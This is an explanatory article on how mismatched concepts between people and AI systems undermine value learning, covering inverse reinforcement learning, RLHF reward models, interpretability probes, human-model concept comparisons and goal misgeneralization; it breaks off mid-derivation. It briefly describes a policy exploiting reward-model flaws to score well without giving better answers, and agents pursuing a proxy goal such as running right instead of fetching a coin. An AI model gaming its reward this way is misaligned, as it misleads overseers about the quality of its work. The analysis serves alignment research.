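# When humans and AI use different concepts: what breaks in value learning

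## What does it mean for a person and a model to use different concepts?

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices, ratings or statements. Engineers use it when they cannot write a goal down. The rules of chess supply a goal (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and a program can become superhuman by playing itself for that score. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody has such a score for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. For tasks like these, a learning algorithm is given evidence of what people want and infers a goal that would explain it.

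Suppose a person teaches a household robot to throw away rubbish. While it watches, she puts used tissues, balled-up receipts and sweet wrappers in the bin, and leaves mugs, books and chargers where they are. She makes no mistakes. The robot learns to bin small crumpled objects, a rule that fits every example it has seen. For weeks it makes the same choices she would, until a crumpled banknote falls out of a pocket and the robot bins it.

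A concept is a way of grouping situations that a person or model uses to predict, judge or act. The owner groups things by whether anybody still wants them, while the robot groups them by size and shape. A concept does not need a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description. An ontology is the whole set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. Concept mismatch is a difference between the concepts behind human feedback and the concepts the model uses to interpret it.

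Real systems have made the robot's mistake. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite an image classifier that learned to use the label "wolf" for the snow behind the wolves in its pictures. They trace the problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a native speaker say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the linguist sees is consistent with all three.

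### How a machine infers what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what someone did in each situation. It assumes that the person was trying to collect as much reward as possible over time, with some randomness, so that better actions are likelier but never certain. The algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. In a common version the reward is a weighted sum,

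$$r(s,a)=\theta_1 f_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_K f_K(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and each $f$ a feature. A feature is a measurable property of an input or of a model's internal state, and it may or may not match a human concept. The designers list the features beforehand; only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. The algorithm guesses some weights, works out how a person with those weights would behave, and compares how much of each feature turns up in the predicted and the recorded behaviour. Then it shifts the weights to shrink the gap and goes round again.

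The largest published application of the method that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They also stress that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The list of features adds another difficulty. If a driver avoids a street because children play there, but the list holds only distance, traffic and hills, the algorithm has to explain the detour by one of those. Newer versions let a neural network build the features, so the groupings come from training instead of a designer's list.

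Developers of language models more often collect choices between two answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a model that scores outputs as people would judge them. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and answers $a$ and $b$,

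$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If $a$ scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose $a$ about 73% of the time, and if $a$ scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions.

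In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A single choice therefore moves each weight in proportion to how much the answers differ on that feature. The vote for the Ramaphosa answer raises the weight on being right, but also the weights on being long, hedging and telling people to check. We can find out which of these the person cared about only from other comparisons, where the properties don't all occur in the same answer.

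Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train another model to give answers that score highly, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a model that drifts far enough can exploit the flaws to score well without giving better answers.

### Three ways for concepts to differ

One side may lack a concept altogether. The rubbish robot has no concept of money, so it can't assign money a different value. If a crumpled banknote and a crumpled receipt have identical features, the formula gives them identical scores under any weights. However many times the owner says she would rather lose the receipt, the predicted probability of that preference stays at 50%. Rane and colleagues describe a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian; in their account, the system had no concept of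 someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

The person can also be the one who lacks a concept. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk on communication between people and machines, represents human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. In the machine-only part, she places a famous 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo, which Go players still cannot quite generalise from. She compares such concepts to the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. A listener from elsewhere needs to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand the word.

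Now suppose the robot has a concept of money, but its lessons are different. The owner's single concept of rubbish includes both tissues and apple cores. The robot's sensors sort the same things into two groups, dry and light or wet and heavy, with no group that covers both. All her lessons happen to involve dry things, so the robot clears tissues correctly but leaves the apple core on the carpet. It can represent everything she means by rubbish, but only as two separate concepts, and what it learns about one does not carry over to the other. In the weighted sum, her one value is split into two weights, and her lessons have set only the weight for dry things.

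A person and a model may also both have a concept but draw its boundary in different places. For example, a robot and its owner may both distinguish empty cups from full ones, but the robot counts a cup as empty when it is less than a tenth full, while the owner doesn't if there are two sips of coffee left. They agree about nearly every cup, so the difference can stay hidden for a long time. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) goes further and predicts that careful inspection would reveal differences even in concepts that people and machines seem to share. The paper uses this as a premise and doesn't measure it.

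A toy robot with a handful of features may make missing concepts look more common than they are. Language models compute thousands of features for each answer. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 in GPT-3. A network of that size might well represent the difference between a banknote and a receipt and still throw both away. We have to examine its internal features to tell whether it lacks the distinction or doesn't use it.

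### Reading concepts off a network

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, with one for each neuron. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated to a person, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is the direction for "money", then the product $v^\top h$ estimates how strongly the input registers as money, and adding more of $v$ to $h$ should push the network's behaviour towards money. Many concepts behave roughly like this, but others do not, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation.

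A probe is a small classifier used to test whether a network's activations contain a concept somebody has already thought of. An experimenter runs pictures of banknotes and receipts through the network, records the activations and trains the probe to tell from them whether each picture showed a banknote or a receipt. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the activations contain that information. A powerful enough probe can succeed by memorising quirks, so careful experimenters train a second probe on random labels and count only how much better the first one does.

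Even when a probe gives a clean result, the network may not use the information later in its computation. The robot might represent "banknote" while its reward depends only on crumpledness. One check is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether behaviour changes. If it does, the network was probably using the information, provided that the deletion left everything else intact. An unchanged result proves little, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

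Sparse autoencoders need no list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx Dz,\qquad \text{with most entries of } z \text{ equal to zero.}$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary, and $z$ records which entries are active and how strongly. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many entries at once. After training, a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate an entry most and names it, for example "borzoi detector". Barez and colleagues caution that these names reflect human choices that may be subjective. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) disputes some of the method's assumptions, including that a sparse description is an interpretable one.

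The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits among them. Barez and colleagues use the word only for internal structures that correspond to a concept people can interpret. That narrower usage is risky for the study of mismatch because it makes every feature match an interpretable concept by definition.

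### Different concepts or different values?

Suppose two flatmates find the banknote on the floor, and one wants to put it in the rent jar while the other wants to spend it on beer. They both group it with money but rank the outcomes differently, so they differ in values. The robot differs from them in concepts, because it groups the banknote with tissues and bins it without considering money at all. The two kinds of difference can look alike to an observer, since either way the banknote ends up where somebody did not want it. The flatmates can bargain over their difference, but bargaining with the robot over how much tidiness is worth would either leave it binning banknotes or stop it binning tissues too.

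An observer who mistakes a difference in concepts for a difference in values will misread what a person wants. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman standing in a bike lane who doesn't know what a bike lane is. An observer who assumes she does may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. In the paper's experiment with simulated mazes, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm made the same kind of error.

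The position paper *Concept Alignment* argues that people and machines have to align their concepts before they can align their values. What a person can value depends on the concepts she has, so two parties who accept the same sentence about values may not agree on anything if they use its words for different things. The paper gives the example of a child and an adult sharing juice. The young child, who has no concept of volume, thinks the taller glass holds more, even after watching someone pour equal amounts. Both may want to divide the juice fairly, but they will still disagree about whether the division is fair. Rane and colleagues add that RLHF works on behaviour, and that nobody knows whether the changes it makes encourage human-like concepts.

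Values do seem to depend on concepts, but the claim that concepts must be settled first is less convincing. The algorithm in the 2023 paper infers the person's picture of the task and her preferences together, from the same actions. Nor do the concepts have to match completely. The position paper allows that two people can understand each other well enough even if one thinks of a red apple and the other of a green one. The robot can do its job without a concept of a sonnet, but it needs a concept of money because the owner's wishes about what goes in the bin depend on money. So the defensible claim is only that a model needs the distinctions on which the person's values depend, in the situations it will meet, and that its reward has to use them.

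## How far do the concepts of today's models differ from people's?

Psychologists have measured human concepts since the 1970s by asking people how well an item fits a category, or which of several items are most alike. Researchers now compare the results with models' answers to the same questions, or with how models represent each word internally. They can use either method to get an idea of how often models draw the same distinctions as people, but not to determine whether a particular reward uses the right ones.

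### Categories and their typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, in which people rated how good an example of its category each item was. An orange, for instance, is a typical fruit and a squash is not. Shani and colleagues compared these ratings with more than 40 open models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

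A language model represents each word by an embedding, a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar ways tend to get similar lists. To see whether the embeddings fall into human categories, Shani and colleagues used k-means, a procedure that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster. They asked for as many clusters as there were human categories and measured the overlap by adjusted mutual information (AMI):

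$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I(U;V)-E[I]}{I_{\max}-E[I]}.$$

Here $I(U;V)$ is how much you learn about an item's human category from its cluster, $E[I]$ is the value expected from random sorting, and $I_{\max}$ is the value for a perfect match. The score is therefore 0 on average for random sorting and 1 for identical groupings. A score of 0.55 doesn't mean 55% of the items are in the right group.

Every model beat chance. The average score was about 0.45 at the input layer, where a word has the same embedding in every sentence, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, simple word embeddings from years before today's language models, came close to the larger models' best scores. Broad categories such as furniture and birds seem easy to learn from text. In one model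 that Shani and colleagues followed through training, most of the agreement appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name. They then compared this closeness with people's typicality ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. BERT reached 0.38, but most models stayed below 0.2, and most text generators, such as Llama and Qwen, were below 0.15. The layers that sorted items best into categories did worse on typicality than the input layer.

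These low correlations are weaker evidence of a mismatch than they look. The test assumes that a model represents typicality as closeness to the word "bird", but the model might represent it along some other direction. A probe trained on the typicality ratings could find information that cosine similarity misses.

### Do models compress more than people do?

Shani and colleagues explain the difference by compression. They score any grouping $C$ of the items $X$ by

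$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group tells you about which item it is. For eight items, it is one bit if they are sorted into two groups of four and two bits if they are sorted into four pairs. The second term measures how far the embeddings $e_i$ lie from the centre $\bar e_c$ of their group, so it grows when a group contains things the model represents differently. Lower scores are better. With the weight $\beta$ set to 1, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that look inefficient but support flexible reasoning.

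The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. K-means chooses clusters to make the second term small, which measures distances in the model's own embedding space. People formed their categories without reference to that space, so those categories are at a disadvantage. Clusters borrowed from a different model would probably score worse too. A fairer test would also score both groupings in a space built from people's judgements of similarity. The $\mathcal{L}$ scores also did not track performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

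### Asking the model instead of reading its embeddings

Most of these measurements concern single words in open models. Shani and colleagues could not test GPT-5 or Claude, whose embeddings are not public. People will use whole sentences to teach a frontier model what they want, and a model's answers can be closer to people's than its embeddings are.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods directly in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They used the odd-one-out task, in which a person or model is given three objects and picks the one that doesn't belong. They calculated the similarity of each pair among 48 objects, once from a model's choices and once from its embeddings. For Qwen2-VL, which processes both images and text, the similarities from its choices correlated with the human ones at 0.70 and those from its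 embeddings at 0.42. For the text-only Llama 3.1, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.49. Embeddings can therefore make a model look much less human-like than its choices do, though not always.

Du and colleagues also gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the 4.7 million triplets that people had already judged, covering 1,854 objects. They fitted 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", to each set of answers, so that objects with high weights on the same dimensions come out as similar. Gemini had 42 dimensions that correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, and ChatGPT had 31. That threshold is low, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance.

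The dimensions that did not match resemble the case of the robot with two concepts for one kind of rubbish. People had a single "fluid-related" dimension, while Gemini had one for containers and another for fluids. Conversely, Gemini had a single dimension for insects where people had two, "animal-related" and "disgusting". Neither model had a dimension for red or black, although people used both.

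Part of ChatGPT's gap may come from its input, because it read dictionary-style descriptions while people looked at pictures. Words can carry much of what a picture does. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to judge 100 scenes and, separately, 100 captions, and the two sets of judgements converged. But a definition of a fire engine may not mention that it's red. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found the same weakness across about 4,442 words. Models came closest to human ratings on properties unrelated to the senses, did worse on sensory ones and did worst on those to do with movement. Training on images brought models closer to the human ratings.

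How closely a model matches people also depends on the task used to compare them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested GPT-3 on different tasks. Similarities taken from GPT-3's triplet choices accounted for 80% of the variance in those taken from people's triplet choices. When GPT-3 rated pairs of objects instead, the figure fell to 14%. People's answers were much more consistent across tasks. For a model like GPT-3, agreement with people on one task is therefore poor evidence of agreement on another.

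Newer models follow instructions far better, but they have not steadily become more human-like on these tests. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used each model's answers to build a map of 128 objects, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the human map. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, was the best predictor of a close fit. The fit also correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But GPT-5.4, the most capable model they tried, fit the human map less closely than some open models with much lower scores, and FastText's simple word embeddings did notably well.

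One possible reason is that the question doesn't specify how the objects should be similar. A capable model may choose a sensible basis for comparison that most people wouldn't, and could perhaps switch if asked. The result is still evidence against the idea that concept mismatch will disappear as models get better. Studdiford and colleagues found the closest agreement on concrete objects and typical members of a category, and less on words with several meanings. Many of the words people use to state their values are abstract and ambiguous.

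### Are models converging on one representation?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they were trained on. Some theorists expect this for mathematical reasons. They argue that certain hidden variables, called natural latents, are useful to any learner. If the hypothesis is right, and people's concepts reflect the same reality, models' concepts should become more like people's as models improve.

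The main test uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers list the ten other pictures that a vision model places nearest to it. They then list the ten captions that a language model places nearest to that picture's caption, and count how many belong to the same ten pictures. With 1,024 pairs, about 1% of the neighbors would match if the models were unrelated. The overlap rises as the language models get better.

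Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a flaw in some of the other evidence. Global measures, which compare all the distances at once, tend to rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity to detect. Wider networks look more alike by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, recomputed the highest score many times, and used those scores to set a threshold. They then counted only the amount by which the real pairing exceeded it. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and one common global measure fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap in neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which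 things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can erase a trend when it is applied to the best score over many layers. In the LLaMA-1 models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared language models at a fixed middle or final layer instead, the trend kept its direction after correction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

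They also reply to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which found that the overlap in neighbours collapses on larger sets of pictures. A picture's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of a million than in a set of a thousand, so a larger set makes the test stricter. When the number of neighbours grew with the set, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the shortest network of links that joins all the items as evidence of agreement on a larger scale. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence mostly repeats the local result.

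There is good evidence that models come to resemble each other, at least locally. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) favors the modest interpretation that different models may learn a similar statistical model of their data, without any claim about a single underlying reality.

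Even if the modest reading is right, models' concepts could still differ from people's. These tests compare models with other models, which could share a way of grouping things that people don't use. The tests also don't rule out concepts that only a machine has, like those researchers have extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. And two systems can agree about which things are close neighbours but disagree about the larger groups. For example, a robot and its owner might both place a crumpled banknote next to other banknotes, but disagree about whether banknotes belong with receipts or with coins.

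### Retraining vision models on human judgements

Vision models have trouble with broad categories. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) describe an image classifier that placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their texture, colour or background. They try to correct such errors with human data.

Muttenthaler and colleagues started from the same human odd-one-out choices that Du and colleagues used, which came from 12,340 people. The choices cover 1,854 objects, too few to retrain a large model, so they first adjusted an existing vision model's representations to predict both what people chose and how uncertain people were. This teacher model's choices matched people's on 61.7% of new triplets, and inconsistency among people limits any model to about 67%. They then used the teacher to label ten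 million triplets of ordinary photographs and trained other vision models to reproduce those labels.

To test the result, they collected new human judgements on three kinds of triplet: three broadly different things, three things from one category, and two things from one class with one from another. Guessing would score 33%.

| Kind of triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
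|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–58% for most models | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before retraining, the weakest model was barely better than guessing on broadly different things. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly beat the better vision models, but did clearly worse than the retrained ones. Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

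The retrained models also got better at ordinary tasks. They improved in 32 of 40 comparisons that tested how well they recognised classes from a single example of each. This is encouraging for value learning because it suggests that a modest amount of human data can move a model's concepts towards people's without making the model less useful. But the data covered how people group photographs of objects, and nobody has shown that the method would work for concepts such as consent or fairness.

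### How much do people differ from each other?

The difference between a model's concepts and people's is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's concepts differ from each other. Marti, Wu and colleagues (*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, 2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, twice each. People repeated their answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing.

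Marti and colleagues then grouped people whose answers formed the same pattern. Their statistical model adds a group only when people differ from each other by more than their own inconsistency would explain. They estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. The chance that two random people share a concept was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people said whether features such as "graceful" applied to a seal, gave similar numbers.

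They also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%, and take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That reading can't be right, because if a share $p$ of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is never below one half. The reported figure must be on some other scale, so we can't compare it directly with the 88%. The estimates of how many variants exist don't depend on this figure.

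People were mostly unaware of these differences. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

The differences extend to the words people use to state values. In *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, researchers used brain activity to identify which concept someone was thinking about. For "causality", their accuracy was 0.89 among English speakers and 0.80 among Mandarin speakers, but only 0.62 across the two languages. Mandarin speakers also took "equality" more in its mathematical sense and less in its social one. The samples were small. *Centroid analysis* cites a study of 500 Reddit users that found meanings varied between users and also within a user across topics. Studies that average over many people hide these differences, as *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers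 on abstract concepts, points out, so a model that matches the average may not match any actual person.

The natural way to test whether a model differs from people more than they differ from each other is to treat it as one more participant. If it agrees with individual people less often than they agree with each other, by more than sampling error, the gap is larger than the usual gap between two people. A stricter test would require the model's agreement with the other participants to be lower than that of, say, 95% of people.

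A model can agree with people more often than individual people agree with each other. Suppose 70% of people pick one object in a triplet and 15% pick each of the others. Two random people then agree 53.5% of the time, but a model that always gives the most popular answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time and with the majority every time. This is how the retrained vision models could score 66–69% on broadly different things when agreement among people was 62%. Their scores measure agreement with the majority answer, so they don't show that the models judge more like humans than a person does.

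By this standard, the vision models showed a gap before retraining. When the things compared were broadly different, the models agreed with people 5 to 26 percentage points less than people agreed with each other, even though the models only had to match the majority answer, which is easier. After retraining, the test no longer detects a gap for these comparisons, though a small one remains for things from a single category. Shani and colleagues' 0.55 can't be judged this way, because they compared models with categories and ratings pooled from many people. Two people who each sorted the 1,049 items might also score below 1 when compared with each other.

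Even a gap smaller than the one between people could be too large for value learning, because average agreement counts every item equally. A robot could agree with its owner about more objects than her flatmate does and still throw away money, which the flatmate doesn't do.

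## Why do more and cleaner labels not repair a concept mismatch?

When a model learns the wrong thing from human feedback, the obvious response is to collect more feedback and check it more carefully. If the trouble is random error, this works very well. Suppose people label items as rubbish or not rubbish, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With 25 labels per item, a majority vote is wrong only if at least 13 of them are:

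$$P(\text{majority wrong})=\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{25-k}\approx 0.0004.$$

A single label is therefore wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of five labels about 6% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 about 0.04% of the time.

Training a reward model on many noisy comparisons has an effect similar to taking a majority vote. Suppose people prefer answer $a$ with probability $p$, and random slips reverse a fifth of their choices. The share of recorded choices that favour $a$ is $0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.6p$, which is above one half exactly when $p$ is. As long as the model can fit each comparison, the slips shrink the differences between scores but don't reverse any of them.

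All of this depends on the errors being random. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as variation that doesn't push labels in any particular direction, and systematic error as a consistent, predictable departure from what the label is meant to measure. If all 25 people mistake a faded banknote for a receipt, they will vote unanimously for the wrong label. The rubbish robot's owner labels everything correctly, but her labels can't teach the robot to tell a banknote from a receipt while its features for the two are identical.

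### What training removes and what it keeps

An experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) shows the difference between the two kinds of error. The researchers took the features that a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family computes for a set of science questions. They trained a simple classifier, the teacher, on only some of these features and had it label 13,000 new examples. Then they trained a student on the teacher's labels and let it use all the features. For comparison, they trained another student on correct labels, after randomly flipping enough of them to match the teacher's accuracy.

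The student trained on labels with random errors became much more accurate than its labels, while the student trained on the teacher's errors hardly improved on the teacher. The second student agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so it had copied some of the mistakes. The researchers also added random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features, and the student trained on them became about as accurate as that teacher. Training had removed the noise but kept the errors caused by the teacher's missing features.

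This was an artificial test with simple classifiers, and models don't always copy their teachers' mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a mathematical bound for when a student can correct them. The student must be unable to fit the mistakes without making additional errors. If the right rule is easy to express in the model's own concepts and the teacher's mistake is hard to express, the model may end up more accurate than its labels. This advantage disappears when the mistake is easy to reproduce. In another test from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into each question. Students closed 0.2% of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

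### Clean labels that still teach the wrong thing

At least three problems remain after voting, and each has its own remedy. The model may have no feature for the concept, the data may never separate two features, or the judge may not perceive the feature.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup. A person pushes the arm down because she wants cups to stay close to the table, but the robot's features don't include distance to the table. A standard algorithm treats her push as evidence about the features it does have and changes their weights. Keeping a probability for every possible set of weights doesn't help, because the algorithm only compares those sets with each other, and none of them is right.

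Their remedy is to have the robot estimate how well it can explain the person at all. It models the probability of a push $u$ as

$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)},$$

where $C_\theta(u)$ is the cost of the push under the weights $\theta$. If $\beta$ is zero, the person pushes at random, and if it is very large, she pushes almost perfectly. Most algorithms fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the weights. When no weights make her pushes look sensible, the estimate of $\beta$ is low and the robot learns little from them. In an earlier paper on the method, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), this significantly reduced unintended learning and preserved performance when the robot did have the right features. But it only limits the damage. Somebody still has to add the missing feature, as the paper acknowledges.

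Carelessness would also produce a low $\beta$, so the robot can't tell from one push whether the person is careless or cares about something it can't represent. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may explain such a push fairly well with the features it has and attribute the rest to slight noise. They expect this to happen more often with a richer set of features. Resolving the ambiguity takes a lot more input, preferably varied, because each push may fit some set of weights but eventually no single set will fit them all. More feedback can therefore help reveal that a concept is missing, but it doesn't supply the concept. Bobu and colleagues tested only motion planning with a few features.

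*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the second problem, data that never separate two features, in a case with no human error. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the feedback was perfect. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had always earned the same reward in training, and more levels of the same kind would not have changed that.

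Changing a few training levels helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent look for coins anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, agents kept using the upper right corner as a guide until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large region.

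In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The researchers found that the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designer cared about shape but not if they cared about colour, and the training data doesn't show which. Someone has to provide an example where only the colour or only the shape matches, or answer a question about one. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that works out what to ask by comparing unlabelled new levels with the old ones and forming two candidate rewards. It could then show a person a typical image for each. With no reward information from the new levels, this agent found the coin about 65% of the time, more than twice as often as a standard agent.

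The same thing happens when models learn from preferences. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that learned rewards picked up features unrelated to why one option was better, and that removing those features from the input fixed some of the failures. Noise in the preferences made generalisation worse, so clean labels are still worth having, but they can't separate features that always occur together.

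The clearest evidence about judges who don't perceive a feature comes from AI judges, because experimenters can control exactly what they see. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about house extensions and then answered that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor, although one of them did. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. It caught the error once it also saw the passages.

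The same pattern held on a public test of whether documents support the claims made about them. Kumar and colleagues scored three judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The worst judge with the document scored 0.775, while the best judge without it scored 0.587, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. This gap is large, although most of the quantitative predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed. In a separate test, showing a judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors.

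Feedback from a judge that can't see what matters may be worse than no feedback. When Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers on the advice of a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%, and further rounds of advice lowered it more. Telling the models to revise without any advice raised the share from 84% to 87%.

### Working out what the feedback leaves open

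If we know what a judge perceives, we can calculate what her feedback can and can't reveal. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, do this with linear algebra. They describe any behaviour $\xi$, such as a story or a piece of code, by how strongly it has each of the features the judge cares about. The features here are human concepts, such as scariness. The list of strengths is $\lambda(\xi)$, and the list $R$ says how much the judge likes or dislikes each feature. The true value of the behaviour is the weighted sum

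$$G(\xi)=\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle=\sum_\omega \lambda(\xi)_\omega R_\omega .$$

The judge doesn't necessarily rate the behaviour by its actual features. She sees an observation $o$ and forms a belief $\epsilon(o)$ about how strongly each feature is present, so her rating is $\langle\epsilon(o),R\rangle$. If we stack the actual strengths $\lambda(\xi)$ as the rows of a matrix $\Lambda$, and her beliefs $\epsilon(o)$ as the rows of a matrix $E$, then

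$$G=\Lambda R,\qquad \text{ratings}=E R .$$

Lang and Forré call $\Lambda$ the ontology and $E$ the feature belief function. Suppose for now that the learner knows both matrices and has an exact rating for every observation, so only $R$ is unknown.

Two lists of weights $R$ and $\tilde R$ give the same ratings exactly when $E(\tilde R-R)=0$. The values they assign to behaviours then differ by $\Lambda(\tilde R-R)$. The ambiguity, the set of differences in value that the feedback can't detect, is therefore

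$$\text{ambiguity}=\Lambda(\ker E),$$

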